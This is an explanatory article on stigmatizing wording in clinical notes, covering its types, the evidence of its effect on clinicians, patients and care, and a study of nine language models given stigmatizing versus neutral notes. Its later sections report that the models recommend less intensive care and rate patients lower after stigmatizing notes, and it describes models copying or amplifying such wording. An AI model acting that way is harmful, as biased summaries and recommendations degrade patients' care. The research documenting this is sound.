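# Stigmatizing language in AI output: how models inherit it and whom it influences

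## What stigmatizing language is and how it can reach a model's output

A doctor who sees a man with knee pain for the second time could write, "He claims that his symptoms have not improved since our last visit," or "His symptoms have not improved since our last visit." Both sentences describe the same symptom over the same period, but by writing "claims" the doctor also suggests, without giving a reason, that the man may not be telling the truth. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote both sentences for a vignette in *Artificial Intolerance*. A vignette is an invented case description that researchers give to readers in versions that differ only in chosen ways.

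Stigmatizing language is wording that doubts, blames or demeans a person beyond what the recorded facts require. Neutral description states the same relevant facts without those judgments. In medicine, stigmatizing language can sway the clinicians who read it. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now read, summarize and draft medical records, so they can pass this wording from one clinician to the next.

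### Doubt, blame and maligning

Huang and colleagues sort stigmatizing language into three types. Doubt questions whether the patient's account is credible. Blame attributes a missed treatment or bad outcome to the patient's failings and leaves out the obstacles the patient faced. Maligning demeans the patient's character through a stereotype or judgmental remarks about behavior, mood or social position. The examples below come from their vignettes; the neutral versions for blame and maligning are paraphrased.

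| Type | Typical markers | Stigmatizing | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | claims, insists, supposedly | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" | "still has 10/10 pain" |
| Blame | noncompliant, failed to, refused | "intermittently noncompliant with his diuretics because of 'trouble' getting to the pharmacy" | could not take his diuretics consistently because he had difficulty getting to the pharmacy |
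| Maligning | demanding, angry, narcotic-dependent | "based on a Google search, he has decided he has fibromyalgia" | thinks, after reading up on his symptoms, that fibromyalgia is a possibility |

Loaded words are the easiest form of stigmatizing language to recognize, but punctuation and the choice of detail can also stigmatize. *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* (Park, Saha and colleagues, 2021) quotes a line from one note, "She takes albuterol for 'chronic bronchitis.'" The inner quotation marks cast doubt on the diagnosis and on the patient's grasp of it. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter* (2018) reprints two sentences about the girlfriend of a man in severe pain. In the neutral one, she is "by his side but will need to go home soon". In the other, she is "lying on the bed with shoes on and requests a bus token". The details about the shoes and the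 token may be accurate, but they have no bearing on the man's pain and clearly hint at her class.

Park and colleagues built the typology by closely reading 600 notes that doctors at a US clinic had written in 2017. They fixed no categories beforehand and read in batches of 100 until a new batch yielded no new pattern. They found five kinds of negative language: questioning credibility, disapproval, stereotyping by race or social class, portraying the patient as difficult, and phrasing in which the doctor gives orders ("I have instructed him to"). To help software find such wording, Harrigian, Zirikly and colleagues (2023) set up three labelling tasks in *Characterization of Stigmatizing Language in Medical Records*: credibility and obstinacy, compliance, and descriptors of the patient's demeanor. McArthur and colleagues published a further taxonomy, *How Words Discredit*, in 2026. Huang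 and colleagues cite both later works as a basis for the categories of doubt, blame and maligning.

The categories in these schemes match only roughly. Disapproval covers most of what Huang and colleagues call blame, and the "difficult patient" belongs under maligning, but the doctor's orders have no obvious place among the three types. "Drug-seeking", which Harrigian and colleagues treat as a descriptor, both casts doubt on a patient's honesty and demeans the patient. Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, instead work from a general theory of stigma and distinguish labelling, blame and the suggestion of danger, as in "combative". Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues (2024) reviewed the early literature in *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* and found that definitions varied from study to study,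 so any count of stigmatizing language depends on the definition used.

### Why a list of banned words falls short

Whether a word is stigmatizing can depend on its context. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026), annotators marked "unwilling" as neutral when it described a woman who would not divulge a patient's psychiatric history, but as stigmatizing when it described a patient in childbirth who was "unwilling to continue her IOL" (induction of labor). Harrigian and colleagues similarly had to set aside phrases such as "test claims submitted to insurance", where "claims" does not express doubt about anyone.

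Even ordinary reporting verbs are contentious. Huang and colleagues offer "reports" as the fair alternative to "insists", yet their list of doubt markers includes "reportedly". In *Beyond Words*, Wilfand and Grubbs (2026) go further, contrasting a patient who arrives "with 10/10 pain" with one who arrives "stating he has 10/10 pain". They read the second phrasing as subjective and even suspicious. But a doctor cannot feel the patient's pain, so there is some honesty in recording where the information came from. Attribution probably conveys doubt when the writer picks a verb that implies suspicion or attributes only some statements.

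Clinicians can seldom avoid stigmatizing language by leaving a subject out, because they have a duty to document. Harrigian and colleagues consider this the main difference between stigmatizing language in records and other abusive language, most of which is better left unsaid. The next doctor needs to know, for example, that a patient has stopped taking a blood pressure drug. Park and colleagues would not count "he has not been taking his blood pressure medication" as disapproval, but they do count a note that a patient "had neglected to refill" hers, because "neglected" adds a judgment to the fact.

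This is why the definition includes the clause "beyond what the recorded facts require", which takes judgment to apply. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples of blame, a man "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". In their neutral version, he "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed". This removes the blame, but it also omits that he runs out early and changes "frequently" to "sometimes". A doctor about to prescribe an opioid might want to know that he runs out early and that the overuse is frequent.

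### How records carry wording forward

An electronic health record is the digital system in which hospitals and practices keep a patient's history, including notes, test results, diagnoses and prescriptions. Himmelstein and colleagues describe it as the main means of communication between clinicians in the same practice or hospital and, increasingly, between health systems. Mary Catherine Beach, a physician and co-author of several of these studies, told Johns Hopkins Medicine that a clinician who is new to a patient sometimes has only the record to go on. In *Do Words Matter?*, Goddu, O’Conor and colleagues therefore studied the record as a channel through which one clinician's bias could reach another.

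Clinicians also reuse text, because copying yesterday's note and amending it is quicker than writing a new one. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, traced half of the words in about 104 million notes to earlier documentation, and about half of that duplicated text came from a different author. Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026) point out in *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* that stigmatizing terms are copied forward in the same way. If one resident describes a patient as "noncompliant," the word can reappear in notes signed by people who never formed that opinion.

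Some stigmatizing wording comes from the form rather than from the clinician filling it in. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* describes a large US public health system where staff are replacing "substance abuse" with "substance misuse" in note templates and screening questionnaires. Until someone edits a template, every clinician who opens it starts with the old term already in the note.

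Patients can now read their clinical notes too, because the 21st Century Cures Act, a US law, has required clinicians to give them access since April 2021. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* describes this access as online, in real time and free of charge. A patient may therefore see a remark meant for colleagues on the day a doctor writes it.

### Three routes into a model's output

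A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each word or piece of a word is to come next in a passage, picks one, adds it and repeats the process. These likelihoods depend on billions of numerical settings, which developers adjust on a large body of text until the program's predictions come close to what people wrote. They then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, which makes its replies more useful and usually more polite. After the words "The patient", the model could continue with "reports", "denies" or "claims", and everything earlier in the passage shifts the likelihood of each. The passage that a user or a hospital's software gives the model is called the prompt.

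Training text is the most diffuse route by which stigmatizing language can reach a model's output. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* argues that AI-written notes and summaries inherently reflect the biases of the human-written text used in training. That text can include clinical notes. Harrigian and colleagues, for example, used a version of BERT, an early language model, that other researchers had trained on such notes. But a large body of text also contains guides in which professional organizations advise against terms like "substance abuser", and later training may favor courteous phrasing. Training text seems almost certain to have some influence, but experiments are needed to determine how strong it is and in which direction it pushes a given model.

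Stigmatizing language can reach the output more directly through a patient's record in the prompt. When a hospital uses a model to summarize a stay or suggest a treatment, the prompt includes the earlier notes unedited, with any scare quotes intact. The model can then write "noncompliant" without any learned prejudice, simply by copying it from the notes, since a summary is largely selective copying. Learned associations affect the output when the model goes beyond copying, for instance when it has to advise on how to treat a man whose last doctor described him as "demanding".

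An ambient scribe is software that turns a recorded consultation into a draft clinical note, which the clinician then edits and signs. Doctors rarely tell patients that they are "poor historians" (the clinical term for people who give a muddled account of their illness), so a scribe presumably starts from cleaner wording than a program that summarizes old notes. The model can still add phrasing typical of clinical notes that it learned in training, and the clinician can add such phrasing when editing. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) compares ambient AI drafts with the notes that clinicians finalized from them, a design suited to distinguishing the software's wording from the clinician's.

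The last route is the user's own wording. A nurse who requests a handover note on "a frequent flyer who is drug-seeking again" introduces stigmatizing language even if the record contains none. Patients and relatives can do the same when they ask a chatbot about "addicts". Xavier and colleagues note that a model's output is sensitive to the wording, structure and format of the prompt. Their remark concerns language models in general, so it makes this route plausible but doesn't show that stigmatizing prompts lead to stigmatizing output.

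All three routes can affect the same summary, so it can be hard to tell where a particular word came from. If "noncompliant" appears in a summary but not in the record, the model did not copy it from the record, and the word more likely came from training or the user's request. If the record does contain the word, nobody can tell from the summary alone whether the model would have used it anyway. To separate the routes, researchers have to change one input and keep the others the same.

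### What a model can do with the wording

Take the man with knee pain again, and suppose his record includes the statement that he "refused a referral to a weight management clinic". A model that summarizes the record can treat this wording in several ways:

- It can repeat it, so that he refuses the referral in the summary as well.
- It can strengthen it, for example to "resistant to weight management", which turns one decision into a trait.
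- It can remove it, and write that he declined the referral.
- It can add stigmatizing language of its own. Had the record contained only "declined", a summary with "noncompliant" would be such a case.

Strengthening and adding both count as amplification, because the output then contains harsher stigmatizing language than the source, or more of it. Repeating the language is sometimes what the user wants, as when a lawyer or the patient asks for a verbatim extract. Removing it is an improvement only if the summary still includes the declined referral.

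In all of these cases, a reader can compare the source with the output and see what happened to the wording. But a model may also write in neutral terms and still recommend different care because of how someone worded the record. In the vignette by Huang and colleagues, the man asks for an MRI scan and a consultation with an orthopedic surgeon. The model has to choose between continuing the current plan, ordering the scan, referring him to the surgeon, and doing both. Suppose it chooses both the scan and the referral after reading the neutral note, but the current plan after reading the stigmatizing one. That difference in recommended care between two versions of one case is a decision shift. A doctor who sees only the second answer will find a defensible recommendation in polite language, so the shift shows up only when someone runs both versions and compares the answers.

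Three questions follow. Which of these things, if any, do language models do? How can anyone measure stigmatizing language when the same word may be fair in one note and stigmatizing in the next? And can the kind of written rule that developers publish to guide their models' behavior keep descriptions neutral without losing facts that the next clinician needs?

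## What such language does to human readers and patients

Researchers were studying how stigmatizing language affects clinicians well before anyone tested it on a language model. They use two methods. Some write two versions of one case and randomly assign each reader to one of them, so a difference in the answers that is too large to be chance must come from the text. Others search real records for such language and look at what happened to the patients. The experiments are strong evidence of cause but weak evidence of what happens in real care, and the reverse is true of the record studies.

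### Two notes about one patient

Goddu and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2018. They recruited 413 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) at one large urban hospital in the US. Each read one of two chart notes about Mr. R, a 28-year-old man in the emergency department with severe pain from sickle cell disease, an inherited disorder in which misshapen red blood cells block small blood vessels. In the stigmatizing note he is "narcotic dependent" and "refuses his oxygen mask". In the neutral note he "is not tolerating the oxygen mask". Johns Hopkins Medicine's example of the girlfriend with her shoes on the bed comes from this pair of notes. The researchers took the stigmatizing phrases from real records at their own hospital. The two notes differ in about 20 places, and a few of the differences are in fact as well as tone.

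Goddu and colleagues measured attitudes with the Positive Attitudes towards Sickle Cell Patients Scale (PASS), a questionnaire for clinicians who treat people with sickle cell disease. Respondents answer each item on a scale from 1 to 5. Some items are about whether the patient exaggerates discomfort, ignores medical advice or tries to manipulate staff. Researchers reverse the scores on these items so that a higher total means a more positive attitude. A reader who simply believes a note's account of missed treatment can therefore give a lower score. Goddu and colleagues used seven of the ten items, for a total between 7 and 35. They left out the three on liking, respecting and empathizing with the patient because nobody had met Mr. R, and instead asked how the note's writer seemed to feel about him.

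Readers of the neutral note averaged 25.1, and readers of the stigmatizing note averaged 20.3. The 4.8-point gap is 17 percent of the 28-point range. The average per item was about 3.6 for the neutral note, on the favorable side of the midpoint, and 2.9 for the stigmatizing note, just below it.

Only the residents made treatment decisions. They first chose a painkiller from four options, ranging from ketorolac, a non-opioid, to a high dose of hydromorphone, a strong opioid. Then they read a nurse's entry from an hour later and decided what to do next, such as repeating the dose, raising it, or telling Mr. R that it was too early for more opioids. The two answers together gave a score from 2 to 7, with higher scores meaning more intensive treatment. Residents averaged 5.3 after the neutral note and 4.7 after the stigmatizing one, a difference of 12 percent of the scale's range.

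These figures include the journal's October 2018 correction. The paper's abstract originally gave 25.6 and 20.6 for attitudes and 6.22 and 5.56 for pain treatment. Both gaps were slightly larger in the original, but the conclusion is the same.

Many readers noticed nothing wrong with the stigmatizing note. About 45 percent of its readers thought its author felt neutral or positive about Mr. R, compared with 88 percent for the neutral note. Others could name the offending phrases when asked, but they had already rated the patient by then. Some readers took quotations of the patient's own words as a sign of empathy, while others thought the author was using them to hint that he was of low social class or had made up his history.

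Sheth, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees’ Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders*, gave a similar task to 366 medical students from three Chicago-area schools. The students chose a treatment plan for a patient in opioid withdrawal by answering two multiple-choice questions. Those who read the stigmatizing version chose less effective treatment on average, but the effect was small. Wording accounted for 1.3 percent of the variation in scores, equivalent to a difference between the groups of slightly under a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average). How much the students had learned about addiction in medical school accounted for 3.3 percent, though this was not randomly assigned.

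Stigmatizing language seems to affect attitudes more than treatment. Among 75 US residents in physical medicine and rehabilitation, those who read a stigmatizing vignette rated the patient 4.8 points lower than the other group did, a gap close to the one Goddu and colleagues found. Both groups scored similarly on a separate questionnaire about disability, so the wording probably changed residents' views of that patient but not of disabled people in general.

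### What colleagues hear and remember

Clinicians also pass on judgments aloud, including in handoffs, the short briefings they give to the colleagues who take over. For *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes*, Wesevich, Langan and colleagues (2024) recorded several handoffs adapted from real ones about Black patients. The 169 participants, residents and senior medical students at two US centers, each listened to three recordings and were randomly assigned the biased or neutral version of each. After each recording, they answered one multiple-choice question about the clinical content, filled in an adapted PASS and wrote down three takeaways.

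Each biased recording contained doubt, blame or what the researchers call "stereotype", which is roughly the same as maligning. In one, a doctor describes a 74-year-old woman as "grouchy" and advises the listener to stay out of her room if possible. The last two columns show the fall in PASS scores as a share of each scale's range.

| Type of bias | Correct recall, biased against neutral | Fall in PASS, adult patients | Fall in PASS, child patients |
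|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | 77% against 93% | 4% | 5% |
| Doubt | 98% against 93% | 6% | under 1% |
| Stereotype | 89% against 91% | 11% | 13% |

In the recall column, only the difference for blame is too large to attribute to chance, and it would survive a correction for testing three types. Across all recordings, recall was 88 percent after biased handoffs and 92 percent after neutral ones, a difference that could well be chance. Blame reduced recall the most but lowered listeners' opinion of the patient only a little, while stereotype did nearly the reverse. Dislike of the patient is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason listeners forgot things.

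Another possible explanation is that biased language distracts listeners, so that someone who focuses on the word "grouchy" pays less attention to the plan in case of fever. Participants listed a biased or subjective remark among their takeaways 53 percent of the time after a biased recording, against 14 percent after a neutral one. Those who listed such a remark answered the clinical question correctly less often than those who did not (85 percent against 93).

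The figure for blame needs some caution, though, because each type of bias appeared in only one adult case and one child case. In the adult blame case, a woman has diabetes, and the question is what to do if her glucose falls below 300. The correct answer is to let her eat. In the neutral recording the doctor says, "You can remove her NPO [nothing by mouth] status and order her a diet." In the biased one the doctor says, "You can let her eat if she's bugging you." The biased wording is ruder, but it is also a worse instruction because it makes the meal depend on her nagging, and this may explain some of the lost recall. The biased recordings were also more colloquial and, on average, 16 seconds longer.

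### One term at a time

The note about Mr. R contains many loaded details, whereas much of the advice to clinicians concerns single terms. Kelly and Westerhoff (2010), in *Does it matter how we refer to individuals with substance-related conditions?*, tested one such term on 516 clinicians at two mental health conferences. Half read about "a substance abuser" and the others about a person "having a substance use disorder". Those who read "abuser" agreed more strongly that the person was to blame and deserved punitive measures. The two groups did not differ detectably on the other two subscales, which covered the person's threat to society and need for treatment.

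Later authors have sometimes overstated this result. Himmelstein and colleagues cite it, along with a companion study, as evidence that clinicians recommend treatment less often for "substance abusers". The treatment subscale does not support that, at least in this experiment.

Some experiments have found no effect. In 2024, 87 medical students in Oklahoma read cases of depression and schizophrenia in either stigmatizing or person-centered wording. They then rated, among other things, how much they trusted the patient and how safe they would feel in an interview. The two groups' combined ratings did not differ significantly. The test was weak, because only 13 percent of the invited students finished it and group assignment depended on coin flips that the students reported themselves, with suspiciously many reporting heads. The two versions also differed only in isolated words and phrases,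 so the result may mean only that a small amount of stigmatizing language has little effect.

The recommended term doesn't always get the lowest stigma score either. *Adapting the Opening Minds Stigma Scale for Healthcare Providers* compares four names for opioid problems within one stigma questionnaire. "Opioid use disorder", which researchers and clinicians generally consider less stigmatizing, had the highest average stigma score at 38.7, and "opioid dependency" had the lowest at 35.5. The averages are too close to show that "opioid use disorder" is worse than the other terms, but they don't show that it reduces stigma.

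A term can also reduce one kind of stigma while making another judgment worse. Kelly, Greene and Abry (2021), in *A US national randomized study to guide how best to reduce stigma*, tested six common medical and everyday terms for drug-related impairment. More than 3,500 US adults, a nationally representative sample according to the Recovery Research Institute, each read one of 12 vignettes. Readers blamed the person less when the vignette used the term "chronically relapsing brain disease", but they were also less hopeful about recovery, saw the person as more dangerous and thought the person would need continuing care. This makes sense because a brain disease excuses past behavior but also suggests that it will continue. In the same year, Rundle and colleagues found no evidence that belief in a disease model of addiction changed public stigma. If the trade-off is real, anyone who scores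 wording only by how much blame it carries would count "chronically relapsing brain disease" as an improvement and miss that it makes readers less hopeful and more likely to see the person as dangerous.

### What vignettes leave open

A resident answering an online survey only ticks one of four boxes. In an emergency department, the same resident would see Mr. R, talk to him and perhaps call a colleague who knows him. That contact might correct a bad first impression, or confirm it if the doctor's wariness makes the patient wary too. The experiments don't show which is more common.

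These studies also don't show which words influenced readers. Goddu and colleagues compared whole notes and point out that they did not try to separate the effect of quotation marks, for example, from that of blame. They also warn that a single real note would seldom contain as much stigmatizing language as theirs, so its effect would probably be weaker. However, a hospital patient accumulates many notes, and nobody in these studies read more than one about the same person.

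The evidence on treatment comes entirely from trainees. Kelly and Westerhoff recruited practicing clinicians but asked them for opinions rather than prescriptions. In the sickle cell experiment, residents had less positive attitudes than students whichever note they read, but the wording lowered both groups' scores by a similar amount, 5.0 points for students and 4.3 for residents. This suggests that a few years of clinical work don't protect readers from the effect, though it is unknown whether twenty years would.

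All these readers answered right after reading or listening, so the effect could fade by the next day, or grow stronger once a doctor has acted on it and written another note. The samples were also partly self-selected, since 54 percent of those invited took part in the sickle cell experiment and 23 percent in the handoff study. People who care about biased language may have been more likely to take part, or quicker to guess what the researchers were testing.

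### How often clinicians write this way

Estimates of how much stigmatizing language there is in real medical records vary widely, mostly because studies differ in what they count. Himmelstein and colleagues found it in 2.5 percent of 48,651 hospital admission notes. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that puts the share between 43 and 59 percent, depending on whether the text is a discharge summary, a consultation note or a history and physical.

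Clinicians' doubt about patients is the best illustration, because two teams measured it in medical notes and got rates almost a hundredfold apart. Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (*Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, 2025) searched 13 million notes from a US health system for explicit terms such as "claims", "insists", "malingering" and "poor historian". They trained a language model to check the context, so that "he insists he has stopped drinking" counted but "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist" did not, since the second makes a patient look demanding but not untruthful. By this standard, only 0.82 percent of notes undermined a patient's credibility. Lee, Aysola and colleagues (*Race and ethnicity and clinician linguistic expressions of doubt*, 2024) found doubt in 71 percent of 54,936 admission notes.

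Lee and colleagues reached that number by counting expressions that mark how certain a writer is, including routine ones. "Denies" and "complains" have been standard in medical writing for nearly 200 years, and Lee and colleagues accept that clinicians may use them to sound impartial. Doctors are unlikely to disbelieve seven in ten of the people they admit. But the lower figure is surely too low. Beach and colleagues deliberately left out scare quotes and attribution, which are harder to classify, and they call their own count the tip of an iceberg.

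Reported rates also depend on whether a study counts notes or patients. *Home Health Care Clinicians' Use of Judgment Language* reports judgmental wording in about 1 in 10 notes but in the records of nearly 40 percent of patients. The share of patients is higher because patients have several notes each. If every note had an independent 10 percent chance of containing such wording, a patient with five notes would have a 41 percent chance of having at least one note with it. Scroggins, Hulchafo and colleagues (2025), in *Documentation of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records and Birth Outcomes*, also report a share of patients, 49 percent, but they count orders from clinicians and superfluous details such as "unemployed" as stigmatizing. Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, looked for 15 descriptors such as "refused" and "agitated" and found at least one,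 used negatively, for roughly one patient in twelve.

| Study | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Beach and colleagues | explicit terms that undermine credibility, checked in context | 0.8% of notes |
| Himmelstein and colleagues | terms from guides on diabetes, substance use and pain | 2.5% of admission notes |
| Sun and colleagues | 15 descriptors, where used negatively | about 8% of patients |
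| *Home Health Care Clinicians’ Use of Judgment Language* | judgmental wording | about 10% of notes, nearly 40% of patients |
| Scroggins and colleagues | "difficult patient" wording, orders, superfluous social details | 49% of patients |
| Lee and colleagues | any expression of doubt, including "denies" | 71% of admission notes |

Even the figure of 1 in 40 is less firm than it looks. Himmelstein and colleagues flagged 1,197 notes, yet two words on their list of stigmatizing terms, "abuse" and "controlled", appear 5,768 and 16,153 times in the full set. The rule for flagging a note must have been much narrower than the list. A narrower rule makes sense, because the list also includes "failure", which in a hospital usually follows "heart" or "kidney".

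### Whose notes contain it

The disagreement over totals matters less for comparisons between groups of patients, because each team uses the same criteria for all its patients. In most of these studies, clinicians used stigmatizing language more often about Black patients than about White patients.

Himmelstein and colleagues put the gap between Black and White patients at 0.67 percentage points, about a quarter of the overall rate of 2.5 percent. Sun and colleagues found a much larger gap at a Chicago medical center. Black patients made up 61 percent of their sample but 80 percent of those with a negative descriptor, and a review by Barcelona and colleagues notes that their adjusted odds of having one were 2.54 times those of White patients. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and adjustment means comparing patients who are alike in other recorded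 respects, such as age or insurance.) Beach and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.29 for language that undermines credibility. The ratio was 1.50 for language questioning patients' competence, such as "poor historian", and 1.16 for language questioning their honesty. Black patients' notes were also less likely to contain the praise "good historian". Lee and colleagues found a ratio of 1.21, which amounts to only about four percentage points when most notes already contain the wording.

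These gaps could reflect how clinicians describe patients or differences in what there was to describe. People who can't afford their drugs miss more doses, for example, and a doctor has to record that somehow. Himmelstein and colleagues repeated the analysis with the neutral alternatives that style guides recommend and found no racial pattern, which would be surprising if the subject had simply come up more often for Black patients. They also found no sign that a few clinicians accounted for the variation.

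The evidence on racial differences in stigmatizing language is mixed. The Center for Health Care Strategies' *The incidence and disparities in use of stigmatizing language in clinical notes* (2025) summarizes a study of patients with substance use disorder in which the racial gap disappeared after adjustment. Studies also disagree about the term "drug-seeking." Himmelstein and colleagues found it more often in notes about Black patients, but based on only 26 uses, while Beach and colleagues, who had far more notes and adjusted for substance use disorder, found it less often. In *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease*, Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of race, pain and opioids. Patients with sickle cell disease had 2.46 times the odds of a negative descriptor as Black patients without the disease, but about the same odds as patients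 with opioid use disorder. Much of the stigma around sickle cell disease may therefore be about the opioids that patients need for their pain.

If stigmatizing wording lowers a reader's opinion of a patient, as the experiments suggest, it will affect patients more when their notes contain more of it, even if the effect per note is small.

### Errors, births and the problem of cause

*Stigmatizing Language, Patient Demographics, and Errors in the Diagnostic Process* (2024) covers more than 2,300 patients at 29 hospitals who had died or been moved to intensive care. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that reviewers found a diagnostic error in 23 percent of the cases. Stigmatizing language appeared in the notes of 8.2 percent of patients with an error and 4.1 percent of those without. These figures imply that about 38 percent of the patients with such language in their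 notes had an error, against about 22 percent of the rest. After adjustment for race and other factors, the risk of an error was still roughly doubled for patients with such language in their notes.

Scroggins and colleagues report something similar for 18,897 patients admitted to give birth at two hospitals in the northeastern US. Patients whose notes contained any stigmatizing language had 1.68 times the odds of heavy bleeding after birth and 1.36 times the odds of a cesarean in a low-risk pregnancy.

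These numbers could arise even if the words did no harm. The notes and the outcomes come from the same hospital stay, so problems during the stay may have prompted the language. Scroggins and colleagues count "poor effort with pushing" among the phrases that portray a difficult patient, but a doctor might well write that about a stalled labor, which often ends in a cesarean whatever anyone writes. A woman who bleeds heavily may also stay longer and have more notes written about her, which makes a flagged phrase more likely. The researchers adjusted for factors including age, race, insurance and several illnesses, but not for the number of notes.

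Stigmatizing language and diagnostic error could just as plausibly share a cause. A doctor who distrusts a patient may write "claims" and also cut short the questions that would have led to the right diagnosis. Editing the note would then not prevent the error. Scroggins and colleagues lean toward this view. They call stigmatizing language a marker of bias and expect that removing it alone will not address the bias behind it.

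In the same study, "difficult patient" wording was associated with much lower odds of a low-risk cesarean among White patients (odds ratio 0.37), and the link was also reversed among privately insured patients. The researchers suggest that staff may respond to such patients with extra care, which is possible. But because the link changes direction with a patient's race or insurance, it seems more likely to reflect how hospitals treat different people than a direct effect of words on readers.

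*Occurrence of Stigmatizing Documentation Among Hospital Medicine Encounters With Opioid-Related Diagnosis Codes* also reports a null result, this time from real records. It compares 221 hospital stays with and without stigmatizing language in the doctors' notes. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often doctors started medication for addiction, how often patients left against medical advice, what the stay cost or how many patients returned within 30 days. With so few stays, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The hospital also had a strong addiction service, and most of the stigmatizing wording was "substance abuse" rather than anything harsher.

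In the experiments, readers' judgments moved a little or not at all when only a term or a few phrases changed, as with "substance abuser" or the Oklahoma cases. When a whole note leaned against the patient, attitudes and pain treatment both shifted. Across both the experiments and the studies of medical records, negative wording mostly goes with a lower opinion of the patient or with worse care. The experiments show that a note by itself can change how the next reader judges a patient, and the records show that such notes exist and that some groups get more of them. Neither kind of study has tested whether patients do better when a hospital removes such language from its notes. That would take a trial that randomly assigns wards or patients to reworded notes.

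### Patients as readers

Patients react directly to the wording of their notes. Barcelona and colleagues include Fernández and colleagues' survey of 22,959 outpatients in Massachusetts, Washington and Pennsylvania. About one in ten (2,411 people) had felt judged, offended or both by something in their notes. Their complaints included labels and disrespect, but also errors and surprises, which a change of tone would not fix.

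The reaction is probably stronger among people who already expect stigma. In *Among Pregnant Patients With Substance Use Disorder, Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Notes*, Levander (2026) summarizes a survey by Sharko and colleagues of 407 US women with a history of both pregnancy and substance use disorder. The women read two invented notes and answered questions about them. About 79 percent said that the words in their records make them feel different about their care. When asked about specific wording, 63 percent took quotation marks as a sign that the clinician did not believe the patient, and 72 percent took "denies" the same way.

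Clinicians mostly write "denies", as in the routine phrase "denies chest pain", to record that they asked about something and the patient said no. Lee and colleagues would count the word as expressing doubt, though Beach and colleagues would not, and on this evidence most of the women would agree with Lee. The same word can therefore be neutral to a note's professional readers and stigmatizing to the person it describes, so anyone trying to write neutrally has to decide whose reading to go by.

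Forty-five percent of the women had at some point withheld information because they did not want it in their own or their child's record. They were not reacting only to tone, since a pregnant woman who uses drugs has reason to fear what others might do with that fact, however kindly a doctor words it. But where wording adds to that fear, the next note will lack information the clinician needed.

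## What happens when models read stigmatizing notes

Goddu and colleagues could show each student or resident only one of the two notes about Mr. R, because anyone who read both would have recognized the experiment's purpose. A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next unless its user supplies it again, so researchers can give the same model the neutral note, the stigmatizing note and any number of versions in between, and compare its answers.

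Huang and colleagues did this in May 2026 with nine then-current models, four from US companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4) and five from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.0). Mary Catherine Beach, who also worked on the sickle cell experiment, helped write the cases, which cover four conditions that often attract blame or disbelief: sickle cell disease, obesity, alcohol-related cirrhosis (scarring of the liver), and fibromyalgia, a widespread pain disorder that no laboratory test or scan can confirm.

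### One case, from note to score

The obesity case is the man with knee pain. The prompt gives the model the role of a clinician and then presents the note. In the neutral version, the man is 48, has type 2 diabetes and a body mass index of 40, and has had pain in his right knee for three months. He has done six weeks of physical therapy but has not started the aquatic therapy his doctor recommended. He worries that he has torn his meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee. He walks normally, "but with apparent pain" when he puts weight on the leg.

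In the fully stigmatizing version, he "insists" that he has done the physical therapy, he "failed" to start aquatic therapy, and he is "convinced" that he has a tear. His apparent pain becomes "dramatic wincing". The note contains 21 such phrases, which divide fairly naturally into seven that doubt him, seven that blame him and seven that malign him.

The model then picks one of four options. Continuing the current plan scores 0, ordering an MRI scan or referring the man to an orthopedic surgeon scores 50, and doing both scores 100. A model that picks both after the neutral note but only the scan after the stigmatizing one has a decision shift of 50 points. The model also answers questions about the same man from the PASS, the attitude questionnaire from the sickle cell experiment.

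Huang and colleagues ran each case in 128 demographic variants, changing details such as the patient's name, age, gender, race and sexual orientation. Each model received 1,920 queries per condition, or 15 per variant. A count of 15 is consistent with one neutral note and 14 stigmatizing versions: each type of wording alone at one, four and seven phrases, and a mixture of types at one, four, seven, 14 and 21. All models and conditions together received 69,120 queries.

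The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero, so a model should give nearly the same answer whenever it receives the same text. They also turned off reasoning, the steps that many models write out before answering. Reasoning cannot be turned off in Gemini, Claude and MiniMax, so the researchers set it to the minimum for those models.

This simple scoring obscures some changes in advice. A model that switches from recommending the scan to recommending the referral still scores 50. An average drop of 10 points could mean that one answer in ten went from recommending both measures to recommending neither, or that one in five recommended one fewer measure.

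### How the recommendations changed

All nine models leaned toward less intensive care after the stigmatizing notes. The size of the shift varied considerably, and some models' treatment choices changed little in some conditions, but attitude scores fell for every model in every condition.

A single stigmatizing sentence lowered both kinds of score by more than chance would explain, and the scores kept falling as the number of sentences rose to seven. At least for these models, this fills a gap in the research on human readers, which could not isolate the effect of a single "claims" because the note about Mr. R contained so much stigmatizing language.

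A statistically significant effect here is not necessarily a large one. Huang and colleagues show effect sizes in charts and report directions and rankings in the text. If they pooled the nine models, four conditions and 128 variants, each version of the wording received 4,608 answers. A difference of about two points on the 100-point scale would then be statistically significant, even if every answer were either 0 or 100. A two-point difference is equivalent to one answer in 50 changing from both measures to neither.

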